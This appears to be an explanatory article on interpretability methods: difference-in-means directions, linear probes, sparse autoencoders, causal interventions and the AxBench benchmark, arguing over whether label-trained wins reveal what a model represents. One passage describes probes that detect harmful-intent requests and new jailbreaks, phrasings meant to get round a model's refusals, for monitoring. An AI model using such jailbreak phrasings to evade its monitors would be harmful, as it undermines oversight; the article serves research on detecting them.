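# When an interpretability method wins by learning from labelled examples

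## Reading and steering a model's activations, with and without labels

Interpretability research tries to explain what goes on inside neural networks, especially large language models. Much of this work involves two tasks. One is to detect from a model's activations, its internal numbers, whether a concept is present, such as whether a text is about dogs or a statement is false. The other is to change those activations so that the model's output moves towards a concept. Some methods learn to do this from examples that people or another model have labelled as containing the concept or not. Others look for structure in the activations without using labels. Researchers now compare both kinds of method with each other and with simple baselines, but they disagree about what it proves when a labelled method wins. The win may show that someone has understood the model, or it may only confirm that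 learning from labelled examples works.

### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) uses small models such as Pythia-70M, where each activation has 512 numbers. Researchers mostly read activations from the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output. A list of 512 numbers is also a point in a 512-dimensional space, so we can talk about distances and directions between activations.

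A single entry in the list usually means little, because the same entry is high on unrelated texts. Most researchers therefore assume that a concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular mixture of entries. The classic evidence comes from the word vectors of older models, where king minus queen was close to man minus woman, as if a fixed step separated male from female.

Researchers often rely on the idea that networks represent features as directions, but how widely it holds is less settled than this reliance suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the idea, that networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some of them this way. The strong version has counterexamples, such as language models that represent the days of the week in a circle,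 which no single direction can capture. The weak version has plenty of support but is hard to refute, since finding a direction for one concept in one model implies nothing about other concepts or models. Results also depend on how the investigator defines the concept. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear detectors distinguished black stones from white with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, but distinguished "my stone" from "your stone" with 99 per cent accuracy.

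### The labelled route

Suppose a model's activations have two entries, and we give the model six texts. Three are about dogs and three are not, and each group ranges from casual to formal.

| | Casual | Neutral | Formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| About dogs | (5, 0) | (8, 4) | (11, 8) |
| Not about dogs | (0, 0) | (3, 4) | (6, 8) |

Each text has a concept label, either "about dogs" or "not about dogs". The simplest way to use these labels is to average the activations of each group and subtract the non-dog average from the dog average. The dog texts average (8, 4) and the others average (3, 4), so the difference in means is (5, 0).

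To use this vector as a detector, we take its dot product with each text's activations, multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The neutral dog text scores 8 × 5 + 4 × 0 = 40. The three dog texts score 25, 40 and 55, and the other three score 0, 15 and 30. The scores separate the two groups decently but not perfectly, since the formal text without dogs (30) outscores the casual text with them (25).

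The same vector also serves as a steering vector. While the model is producing text, the investigator adds the vector to the activation at one layer, and the later layers run on the altered activation. Adding (5, 0) to the neutral non-dog activation (3, 4) gives (8, 4), the activation of the neutral dog text. In practice, the investigator first multiplies the vector by a number called the strength. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ranked labelled and unlabelled methods side by side in a benchmark, *AXBENCH*. They found that the model followed its instructions less well as the strength increased, whichever steering method they used.

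A linear probe also scores activations by their dot product with a direction, but it finds that direction by fitting. The usual kind, logistic regression, turns each score into a probability and adjusts the direction until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible across the training examples. Unlike difference in means, which uses only the two group averages, the probe takes into account how widely each group spreads around its average. On the six texts, fitting without any penalty on the size of the weights tilts the direction towards (4, −3), which gives every dog text a score of 20 and every other text a score of 0. Formality no longer affects the score, and the detector separates all six texts correctly.

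The tilted direction is worse as a steering vector. Moving (3, 4) along it until the probe's score reaches 20 gives (6.2, 1.6), which corresponds to a text about dogs, but a much more casual one than the original. The probe subtracts formality to correct for it, so adding the probe's direction also lowers the formality.

The numbers here are invented, but the geometry follows one that Marks and Tegmark (2023) described in *The Geometry of Truth* for probes that separate true from false statements. In their experiments, difference in means generalised to new datasets about as well as other probes did, and its directions had more causal effect on what the model wrote. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, computed a range of directions, from the plain difference in means to one fully adjusted for spread, and compared their steering effects at an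 equal side effect on unrelated text. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was nearer the difference in means than the best direction for detection was. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56 per cent more strongly than the difference in means itself, though the gain shrank or vanished once detection and steering used matching texts. Sadeghi and Becker computed their directions from a formula, so their result bears only indirectly on trained logistic probes.

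How far the two directions part depends on the concept. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. For compassion the similarity was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty it was 0.94 and 0.80, and the low figure came from the model in which honest and dishonest examples overlapped more. (The two directions in the dog example also have a similarity of 0.80.)

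### Scoring a detector

The six texts above are the training set, the texts used to fit the detector. A high score on them is only weak evidence that the detector works on other texts, because a flexible enough method can fit any training set. Measuring how well it works requires a test set of labelled texts that were not used to fit it.

Suppose the test set has five texts. Two are about dogs, with activations (7, 3) and (10, 6), and three are not, with activations (1, 2), (4, 5) and (9, 12). The difference in means gives the dog texts scores of 35 and 50, and the others 5, 20 and 45. The standard summary of such scores is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with a tie counted as half, so guessing gives 0.5. Two positives and three negatives make six pairs. The score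 of 35 is higher than 5 and 20 but lower than 45, while 50 is higher than all three, so the detector ranks five of the six pairs correctly and its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The probe direction (4, −3) gives the dog texts 19 and 22 and the others −2, 1 and 0, so it ranks all six pairs correctly and its AUROC is 1.

AUROC doesn't require a threshold between "yes" and "no", so it is convenient for comparing methods whose scores are on different scales. But it can make a detector of something rare look better than it is. For example, a detector might catch 90 per cent of texts about dogs and wrongly flag 10 per cent of the rest. If ten texts in a thousand are about dogs, it flags 9 of them and 99 others, so about eleven in twelve of its flags are wrong.

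Most methods also have settings to choose, such as the layer to read or the steering strength. If someone tries twenty strengths on the test set and reports the best score, that score is partly luck. Researchers can avoid this by choosing settings on a separate validation set and using the test set only once those choices are final. Wu and colleagues, for example, took ten instructions per concept, picked the steering strength on half of them and scored the result on the other half. Validation examples for a detector also have labels, so a method that never trains on labels may still use them to choose its settings.

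### The unlabelled route

A sparse autoencoder starts from activations alone. The idea, as Cunningham and colleagues set it out, is that each activation is a sum of a few directions from a much larger stock. The stock may hold more directions than the space has dimensions, which would explain why single entries look so muddled. The arrangement can work because any one piece of text involves few concepts, however many the whole of the training data may contain. The autoencoder is a small second network that tries to recover the stock. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation $x$ into a long list $z$:

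$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

Here $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ are learned numbers, and ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. Each position in $z$ is a latent, and its value is how active that latent is on this input. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

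Every latent owns one column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, which is its direction, and the columns together form the dictionary. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the latents' activity and so pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight relative to the error. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes a common variant that drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest values. The dictionaries can be very large. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) used one with about 131,000 latents, and none of the paper's autoencoders had more than about 60 latents active at a time.

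The penalty favours directions that rebuild the activations with less total activity, as the six texts show. Suppose the autoencoder has two latents with directions of length 1. With the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the activation (8, 4) is 5 of the first plus 5 of the second, a total activity of 10. With the plain axes (1, 0) and (0, 1), it is 8 of the first plus 4 of the second, a total of 12. Over all six texts, the total is 45 for the first pair and 57 for the plain axes, and no other pair rebuilds all six activations exactly with a total below 45. The first pair consists of the dog direction and the formality direction, in that order, and finding it required no labels.

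To compute the dog latent's activity correctly, the encoder has to weight the two entries in the ratio 4 to −3, which is the probe's direction. The decoder's direction for the same latent is (1, 0), the difference in means. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, similarly describe a sparse autoencoder as a set of linear probes without known labels. They treat the encoder as the detector and take the features themselves from the decoder. Cunningham and colleagues had instead forced the encoder and decoder to share their directions, because they expected the direction that detects a feature to be nearly the same as the one that defines it.

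The example is easy for the method because it has exactly as many latents as concepts. With a third latent, the penalty would favour a direction pointing straight at (8, 4), because reconstructing the activation with it lowers the penalty from 10 to 8.9. But that direction represents "neutral text about dogs", which is not a single concept. The loss rewards short descriptions, which may or may not correspond to concepts.

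### Putting words to latents

The directions in a finished dictionary, called latents, are numbered but not named. To name a latent, researchers collect the texts on which it is most active and ask a language model what those texts have in common. OpenAI tried this first on ordinary neurons, in 2023. Its paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models* gives GPT-4's descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, and a little over 1,000 of those descriptions scored 0.8 or better.

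The pipeline of Paulo and colleagues is typical. They ran a model over 10 million tokens of text and recorded when each latent was active. For each latent, they then showed a second language model 40 short excerpts with the activating tokens marked, and that model wrote a one-line description. To score the description, they gave it to a language model along with new excerpts and measured how well the model picked out those on which the latent was active. The process cost about $200 per million latents.

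These descriptions vary in accuracy. Cunningham and colleagues listed the first five latents of one dictionary, in arbitrary order, and scored each by how well predictions from its description correlated with its real activity. "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, whereas "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written only from the texts that activate a latent most strongly tend to be crisp but too narrow, and miss what the latent does when it is less active. For some latents, the effect on the output is clearer than the pattern in the input. One made the model produce words related to reputation, but no simple description fitted its inputs.

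The scores themselves are unreliable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the text collection, the random sample of excerpts, the describing model and the wording of the description. Together, these choices affected the scores more than the autoencoder's design did. On three of the four scoring methods, the ten best latents from one random sample overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as chance would predict, or less.

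### Why baselines came in

A dictionary for a real language model can't be checked against a list of the features the model really uses, because, as Wu and colleagues note, no such list exists. Reconstruction error and sparsity measure how well the autoencoder met its training objective, not whether its features are meaningful, and description scores vary with the pipeline. Early comparisons therefore set dictionaries against other unlabelled ways of choosing directions, such as picking them at random. Later work turned to tasks with checkable answers, in which each method has to detect a named concept or steer the model towards it, and included simple alternatives such as a difference in means or a request in the prompt. (For a few narrow tasks, researchers have also built a reference dictionary from labelled attributes.) If a dictionary that takes a lot of compute to train does worse than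 a difference in means, it is hard to recommend for that job. But the answers in the detection task are concept labels, and a labelled method has already trained on labels for the concept being tested.

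## The argument that a label-trained winner is ordinary supervised learning

Suppose a difference in means detects texts about dogs better than any latent of a sparse autoencoder does. The argument against counting this win as a success for interpretability has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The method receives examples labelled for a concept C.
2. Its score comes from new examples of C.
3. Such a score measures how well a method generalises from labels, and it measures any classifier or fine-tuning method in the same way.
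4. The distinctive claim of interpretability is to reveal what a model represents or computes, beyond what the investigator supplied.
5. So the win does not support that claim.

The difference in means fits this description well. Wu and colleagues gave it 144 labelled texts per concept, half with the concept and half without. If we put the threshold midway between the two averages, the detector assigns each new activation to the group whose average is closer. This is a textbook classifier called nearest centroid. The calculation doesn't depend on the numbers coming from a language model, and it would also produce a dog detector from the word counts of each text.

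Saying that the method "reduces to" supervised learning means that it takes the same inputs as a classifier (lists of numbers with labels), has the same kind of objective (separating the labelled groups) and is tested in the same way (on new labelled examples). For steering, the counterpart is fine-tuning, which trains the model's own weights on examples of the wanted output. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns detection and steering jointly from labels, so the argument covers it too. These methods can still be useful, and the difference in means may well be the best dog detector available.

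The conclusion doesn't follow, though, because a score can measure generalisation from labels and still depend on what the model represents. To get from (3) and (4) to (5), the argument also needs the premise that the method would have scored about as well even if the model did not represent C. That premise is only sometimes true, and researchers have ways of testing it.

### What a probe can learn by itself

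This worry predates the current benchmarks. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether an accurate probe shows that a model encodes linguistic structure, or only that the probe has learned the task. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. They then trained the same probes on a control task that assigns each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. If "dog" is assigned "adverb", every "dog" is tagged as an adverb. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so the probe has to memorise them. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity.

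| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags. But the larger neural network does almost as well on random tags, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy on real tags is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. Even the linear probe memorised many of the random tags.

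Accuracy also barely distinguished the trained network from an untrained one. A linear probe reached 96.6 per cent on ELMo's second layer and 96.3 per cent on a version whose context layers had never been trained. The selectivities differed more, at 31.4 and 20.6. Hewitt and Liang's explanation is that a word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech, and that probes can read that identity more easily from the untrained version. A dog detector could likewise succeed by picking up the word "dog".

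Control tasks have problems of their own. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls, but objects that the best probe for this one only memorises each word's tag. The control task always gives "love" the same tag, whereas in real English it is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether accuracy on random tags comes from the probe alone. The representation can help too, since it carries information about which word it stands for. The paper's own probe scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the paper, although another of the paper's tests had suggested the opposite. Control tasks remain in use, as in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), but *Information-Theoretic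 Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers a measure that doesn't require tuning probes for selectivity.

A control for the dog detector would need a made-up concept that is learnable from the words in a text. If we labelled whole texts at random, no method could predict the labels of new texts, so every detector would pass. We could, for example, draw a dozen words at random and call a text positive if it contains any of them. If the difference in means detected this concept as well as it detects dogs, we would learn very little about the model from its success with dogs.

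### What success with one direction reveals

A detector limited to one direction has less room to learn the task by itself. With activations of 512 numbers, a linear probe can still fit almost any 144 training texts however we label them, but that doesn't help it with new texts. If a direction computed from 144 texts also sorts new ones, then texts about dogs tend to lie further along it. The investigator's labels didn't create that pattern, so the win does reveal something about the activations.

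A direction learned from labelled examples may not reveal much about the model. Word counts, which involve no language model, would also separate many dog texts along one direction. The direction becomes interesting when the detector does clearly better on the model's activations than on word counts or on the activations of an untrained copy of the model.

A direction that works may also fail to match any single concept in the model. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, trained linear probes on about 4,000 labelled prompts to detect requests with harmful intent. They tested the probes on other datasets and on new jailbreaks, which are phrasings meant to get round a model's refusals. The probes scored close to the maximum, while probes restricted to a few sparse autoencoder latents generalised less well. This was harder than a test on more of the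 same prompts, but it still measured generalisation from labels, just like testing an ordinary classifier under changed conditions. The team did not conclude that the model has a concept of harmful intent. One explanation they considered is that the model has no such basic concept and the probe picks up a mixture of many others.

A commenter on the post compared this to a general whose foreign troops have a slightly different idea of honour from his. To predict what they will do, he needs to understand their idea, but a probe trained on his labels finds the best available match to his own idea. The commenter suggested testing methods on the model's future behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request it has only partly read.

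One could also argue that labels do no harm to a comparison if both methods have them. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison on 113 detection tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They trained standard classifiers on raw activations and logistic regression on sparse autoencoder latents, which they also chose using the labels. Because the labels were equal, a consistent win for the latents would have been evidence that the dictionary's directions suit the concepts, but the latents did not win consistently. With plentiful, balanced data, validation scores favoured them on 14 tasks, and adding them to the available methods slightly lowered the average test score. When the difference in means beats a method that had fewer labels, the comparison lacks this control, and the labels themselves may explain the win.

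### Labels that state a hypothesis

The difference in means has a somewhat better claim to being an interpretability method when it is used for steering. The vector is calculated from labels that mark which texts are about dogs, without optimising the model's output. If adding it makes the model write about dogs, the model's later layers must respond to the vector's direction. But adding a vector can push activations to values that never occur in ordinary text, so the model may not rely on that direction when it runs without steering.

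Interchange interventions reduce this problem by copying part of an activation from one run of a network into another. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, used them to test a hypothesis about a small network trained on a puzzle. The input is two pairs of items, and the right answer is "true" if the items match in both pairs or in neither. The hypothesis was that the network computes whether each pair matches and then compares the two results.

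The inputs (A, A, B, C) and (D, E, F, F) each contain one matching pair and one mismatched pair, so the right answer to both is "false". Suppose we run the network on the first input, but replace the part of the activation that supposedly records whether the first pair matches with the same part from the run on the second input. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now compare two mismatched pairs and answer "true", which it does for neither input alone.

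Geiger and colleagues trained a rotation of the activation space to find the relevant part of the activation, using the answers that the hypothesis predicts for such swaps as labels. They call this distributed alignment search. The method is supervised, but its labels come from a claim about how the network works, and that claim could have been wrong. The network gave the predicted answer in 100 per cent of swaps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) later tested the rival hypothesis that the network copies the first item and computes the answer directly from there. With a rotation, the network gave the answer predicted by this hypothesis only about half the time.

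Geiger and colleagues' second experiment shows how such work can find something that was not in the labels. A language model had to judge whether one sentence entails another when the two differ by a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". The search again reached 100 per cent, this time for a variable recording whether the first word entails the second. The labels covered only entailment, but closer analysis showed that the part of the activation it found split into two pieces, one for the identity of each word. The model was storing the two words separately, not the relation between them.

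This approach belongs to causal abstraction, which treats an algorithm as a simplified description of a network if the two respond alike to interventions. It is a good reply to the claim that using labels rules out explanation. But a search that uses interventions can still learn the task itself, because it is trained on predicted answers. Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation with a flexible, invertible neural network and applied it to language models, using sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other and the model has to name the recipient. The search reached 100 per cent even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. They also proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, a flexible enough map can match any algorithm to any network that solves the same task.

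Two findings from the same work suggest how to limit this problem. The flexible map failed when the names in the test set differed from those in training. Rotations followed the model's own performance during training much more closely than the flexible map did, but were sometimes more accurate than the model itself, so even a rotation may learn part of the task. *CausalGym* (2024) addresses this by adapting control tasks to interventions. The control version replaces the correct next words in the labels with arbitrary ones, "dog" and "give", and a method is scored only on how much better it does on the real task than on the control.

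### Practitioners, and Marks's criterion

Someone who wants to flag dangerous requests to a chatbot may not care whether the method is ordinary supervised learning. A working detector is useful even if nobody understands it, and Smith and colleagues expect linear probes to be useful for monitoring unsafe behaviour in a way that takes little compute. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* urges researchers to check their work against proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for a larger safety goal. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to keeping the field's tools while judging success by a chosen downstream metric.

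The practitioner has a point, but the argument still holds because it is about what the win shows about the model. The distinction starts to matter in practice when a detector has to work in conditions nobody has labels for. Even then, understanding the model isn't always necessary, as the harmful-intent probes worked on new jailbreaks without it.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) argues that the best interpretability techniques tend to be ones that directly improve models, and that sceptics who exclude such improvements define interpretability too narrowly. This counts somewhat against premise 4, but less than it might seem. In one of his examples, the discovery of induction heads (parts of a network that continue patterns from earlier in the text) led to better designs for another type of language model. That improvement followed from a finding about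 how networks work, whereas a label-trained detector can be built without one.

Sam Marks, who studied the difference in means with Tegmark, proposed in a discussion under the DeepMind team's post that a probe should count as a "non-interp baseline" if researchers use it only as a classifier and never use its direction. His later post *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* defines interpretability as techniques that rely on human understanding of a model's internal computation, which excludes such probes. He also thinks interpretability is unlikely to beat ordinary machine learning at controlling behaviour from demonstration data, the kind of data usually used to make steering vectors.

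On this view, whether a vector counts as interpretability depends on how researchers use it. If they use a difference in means only to produce scores for a table, it is a baseline, and its win over sparse autoencoders counts against interpretability as a whole, because the winning method required no understanding. If they examine the vector and find, for instance, that it responds to a quirk of the dataset, they are doing interpretability. Marks accordingly described linear probes that uncover such quirks as "arguably" an interpretability technique.

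The criterion seems right about the benchmark case, but examining a direction doesn't guarantee learning something true. In *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, Marks recalls saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. They looked convincing until a 2018 study found that a network with random weights gave equally convincing maps. He proposes using an insight to beat methods that do without it, in a fair comparison where those methods have the same data. A win can therefore validate interpretability, provided the insight produced it. He sees the most room for such wins where nobody can collect data that isolates the concept.

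### Evidence that would support a claim of understanding

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) adopts three conditions for saying that part of a network represents a property. The part has to carry information about the property, the network has to use that information for its task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. A high test score for the dog detector bears only on the first condition. Even for that condition, the score should be reported with scores from the same calculation on word counts, on an untrained copy of the model and on a made-up concept, all of which should be clearly lower.

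The second condition requires an intervention, because a network can carry information it doesn't need for its task. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) creates such cases by training models on sentence pairs that all share one value of some property, such as past tense. Tense can't help these models tell one class from another, so a probe that detects it has found information they don't need. With the dog vector, we could take a text about a cat, replace the component of its activation along the vector with the one from a text about a dog, and predict beforehand that the model will describe the cat as barking. The prediction should hold for phrasings absent from the labelled texts, since the flexible maps failed on new names. The same swap along the made-up concept's vector should not have this effect.

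The third condition makes the detector's mistakes useful. Suppose the vector gives a high score to a text about a wolf, which is an error according to the labels. If the model continues the text with a lead and a kennel, the model has made the same error, and the vector predicted its behaviour better than the labels would have. If the model continues sensibly about wolves, the vector is tracking something other than the concept the model uses, at least in this case.

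## AxBench: labelled and unlabelled methods in one table

Wu and colleagues released AxBench in January 2025 under the subtitle "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders". Most of those baselines learn from labelled texts and the autoencoders do not, so the comparison helps show how much of a lead comes from the labels. On the benchmark's detection task, the autoencoders trail mostly because they lack labels. On its other task, steering, how a method uses labels matters at least as much as whether it has any.

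### Concepts, texts and judges

The benchmark covers two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers each (10 and 20 in the smaller model, 20 and 31 in the larger). Each of these four settings has its own list of 500 concepts to detect and to steer towards. Wu and colleagues sampled the concepts from descriptions of the latents in Gemma Scope, a large collection of sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind had already released. A language model wrote these descriptions, and the website Neuronpedia lists them. A typical one is "terms related to apple trees".

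This choice should favour the autoencoders, because every concept on the list comes with a latent that supposedly represents it. But that advantage depends on how accurate the latent's description is. If a latent described as "apple trees" responds to fruit in general, the benchmark tests it on the wrong concept.

The language model GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples. For each concept, it wrote 72 training texts by answering instructions in a way that included the concept. The other 72 are ordinary answers to other instructions, taken from a pool that the concepts share. The test set also has hard negatives, which the training set lacks. In these, GPT-4o-mini used words related to the concept in a different sense. For a concept like dogs, a hard negative might be about hot dogs.

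In the detection task, a method gives every token a score, and the highest becomes the text's score. Wu and colleagues compute the AUROC from these text scores.

In the steering task, the model answers general instructions that have nothing to do with the concept, while the method pushes it towards the concept. GPT-4o-mini then rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three things: whether the concept is present (C), whether the answer follows the instruction (I) and whether it is fluent (F). The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

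$$S = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. An answer rated 2 on everything scores 2, and one rated 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5. An answer that never mentions the concept but is rated 2 on instruction and fluency scores 0, although its ratings average 1.33. A vector therefore scores poorly if it is too weak to bring in the concept, or so strong that the answer fails on the instruction or on fluency.

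GPT-4o-mini wrote the training texts and also judges the steered answers. This helps the labelled methods, which get credit for matching the concept as those texts present it. Jørgensen and Hansen ran a small trial with Danish students and found no clear sign that the judge favours some steering methods over others, but they did find on-topic answers that it had given a concept rating of 0.

### How ReFT-r1 works

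ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, learns one direction $w$ per concept and uses it for both tasks. Training starts from an instruction $x$ and a response $y$ that contains the concept. The model reads both, which gives an activation $h_i$ for each token at the chosen layer. The method first computes a detection score for each token:

$$a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_i \cdot w)$$

It then averages the $k$ highest scores in the text and adds that multiple of $w$ to every activation:

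$$h_i' = h_i + \bar{a}\,w, \qquad \bar{a} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \mathrm{TopK}} a_j$$

The later layers run on the altered activations and predict the response word by word. Training adjusts $w$ to make this loss small:

$$L(w) = -\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t};\, h') \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i \notin \mathrm{TopK}} a_i$$

Suppose a text has four tokens with activations (8, 4), (3, 4), (6, 0) and (−1, 2), the direction is currently (1, 0) and $k$ is 2. The detection scores are 8, 3, 6 and 0. The top two average 7, so the method adds (7, 0) to all four activations. The two remaining scores add up to 3, so the penalty is $3\lambda$. If the added vector makes the words of the response more probable, the first term of the loss falls.

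That first term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. Someone who fine-tunes a model on the same responses minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

over the model's weights $\theta$. ReFT-r1 freezes the weights and minimises the same sum over $w$, which in the smaller model means 2,304 numbers instead of more than two billion. The rest of its loss is the sparsity penalty. The formula contains no label, but the supervision is in the responses, which GPT-4o-mini wrote so that they would contain the concept.

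If $\bar{a}$ were a fixed number, ReFT-r1 would add the same vector to every activation, and training it would amount to fine-tuning a single bias term. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) draw this parallel for steering vectors in general in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, but note that bias terms usually enter the network at a slightly different point. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) trained such a constant vector on AxBench in *Steer Like the LLM*. At layer 20 it scored 0.504 on the smaller model and 0.633 on the larger, compared with 0.509 and 0.630 for ReFT-r1. ReFT-r1's detection score therefore adds almost nothing to its steering.

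It does make the direction usable as a detector. If $w$ pointed away from every token in the texts about dogs, all the scores would be 0, so the method would add nothing and the loss could not fall. The direction therefore has to point towards activations that texts about dogs already produce, while the penalty pushes down its scores on the remaining tokens.

### A dictionary made from labels

Wu and colleagues call the wider project supervised dictionary learning. Computing one direction per concept and stacking the directions gives a matrix of the same shape as a sparse autoencoder's decoder, and we can use it in the same way to detect or steer. They expanded this from 500 concepts to 16,000, again using the descriptions of existing latents, and released dictionaries of both ReFT-r1 and difference-in-means directions. Neuronpedia hosts the ReFT-r1 dictionary for layer 20 of the larger model,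 where visitors can search and browse its directions like the latents of an autoencoder. At 72 responses per concept, as in the smaller sets, 16,000 concepts would take about 1.15 million written responses.

A supervised dictionary only partly resembles an autoencoder's. An autoencoder learns its directions together, whereas a supervised dictionary's directions are trained separately and don't have to reconstruct activations. Two concepts that mean nearly the same thing therefore get two similar directions. Separate training also lets anyone add a concept later without retraining the rest.

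The order of work also differs. In a supervised dictionary, the description comes before the direction and determines the training texts, so the description is much less likely to be wrong, provided the texts are good. But someone has to know the concept in advance, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Their list of 16,000 concepts came from autoencoders, and a supervised dictionary could not have produced it, because finding concepts that nobody has named is a separate task.

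### Detection

These are the averages over the four settings for the methods that matter most here.

| Method | Use of concept labels | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Computes the direction | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | Fits the direction | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains the direction | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | None | 0.929 | 0.894 |
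| SAE, latent chosen by labels | Chooses the latent | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Bag of words | Fits the classifier | 0.914 | – |
| SAE, latent chosen by description | None | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoReFT | Trains small edits to activations | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Trains small changes to weights | – | 0.615 |

For detection, "prompting" means giving a language model the concept's description and asking it to rate how much each text contains the concept. For steering, GPT-4o-mini writes a request to include the concept, and that request goes before the instruction. LoRA and LoReFT are forms of fine-tuning that train only a small number of parameters.

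The top three detectors are too close to rank. Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard* gives a score for each of the four settings. ReFT-r1 leads in three of them, but its score drops to 0.869 at layer 31 of the larger model, which puts its average below those of the other two.

The plain autoencoder is far behind them. It orders about three in ten pairs of texts wrongly, compared with one in seventeen for the difference in means. But it had no labelled texts. For the row on label-chosen latents, Wu and colleagues used the same autoencoders and directions, but ignored the descriptions and picked the latent that best separated the 144 labelled training texts. The score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, which closes 90 per cent of the gap to the difference in means. So for most concepts, the dictionary already contained a direction that detects the concept nearly as well as one computed from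 labels, but choosing by description had selected a different latent.

Wu and colleagues warn that poor descriptions limit the autoencoders' performance, and the detection results support this. Comparing the plain autoencoder with the difference in means tests two things together, whether the dictionary has a suitable direction and whether a language model's description leads to it. Autoencoders do much better on the first than the headline result suggests.

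A newer dictionary gives similar results. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a method that divides the space of activations into regions without labels and uses AxBench's labels only to choose a region for each concept. The paper reports an AUROC of 0.937 for this method at layer 20 of the smaller model. The label-chosen SAE latent reaches 0.911 there, and the difference in means reaches 0.946.

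The bag of words, a classifier trained on word counts alone, still scores 0.914. Its gain over the guessing level of 0.5 is 94 per cent of the gain achieved by the difference in means. At layer 20 of the smaller model it scores 0.931, above the label-chosen latent and only just below the exemplar method. The way the texts were generated probably explains much of this, since a language model that has to mention apple trees will tend to use words like "orchard" and "blossom". The hard negatives were meant to make such cues less reliable, but they evidently left plenty of them.

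A detection score of 0.94 on AxBench is weak evidence about what Gemma represents, and the margin over word counts varies a lot. In the larger model, difference in means beats word counts by 0.051 at layer 20 but by only 0.009 at layer 31, where ReFT-r1 does worse than word counts.

### Steering

Labels make much less difference for the autoencoders here. The average steering score is 0.165 when the latent is chosen by its description and 0.157 when it is chosen using labels. If wrong descriptions were the main obstacle, a latent that actually detects the concept should have steered better.

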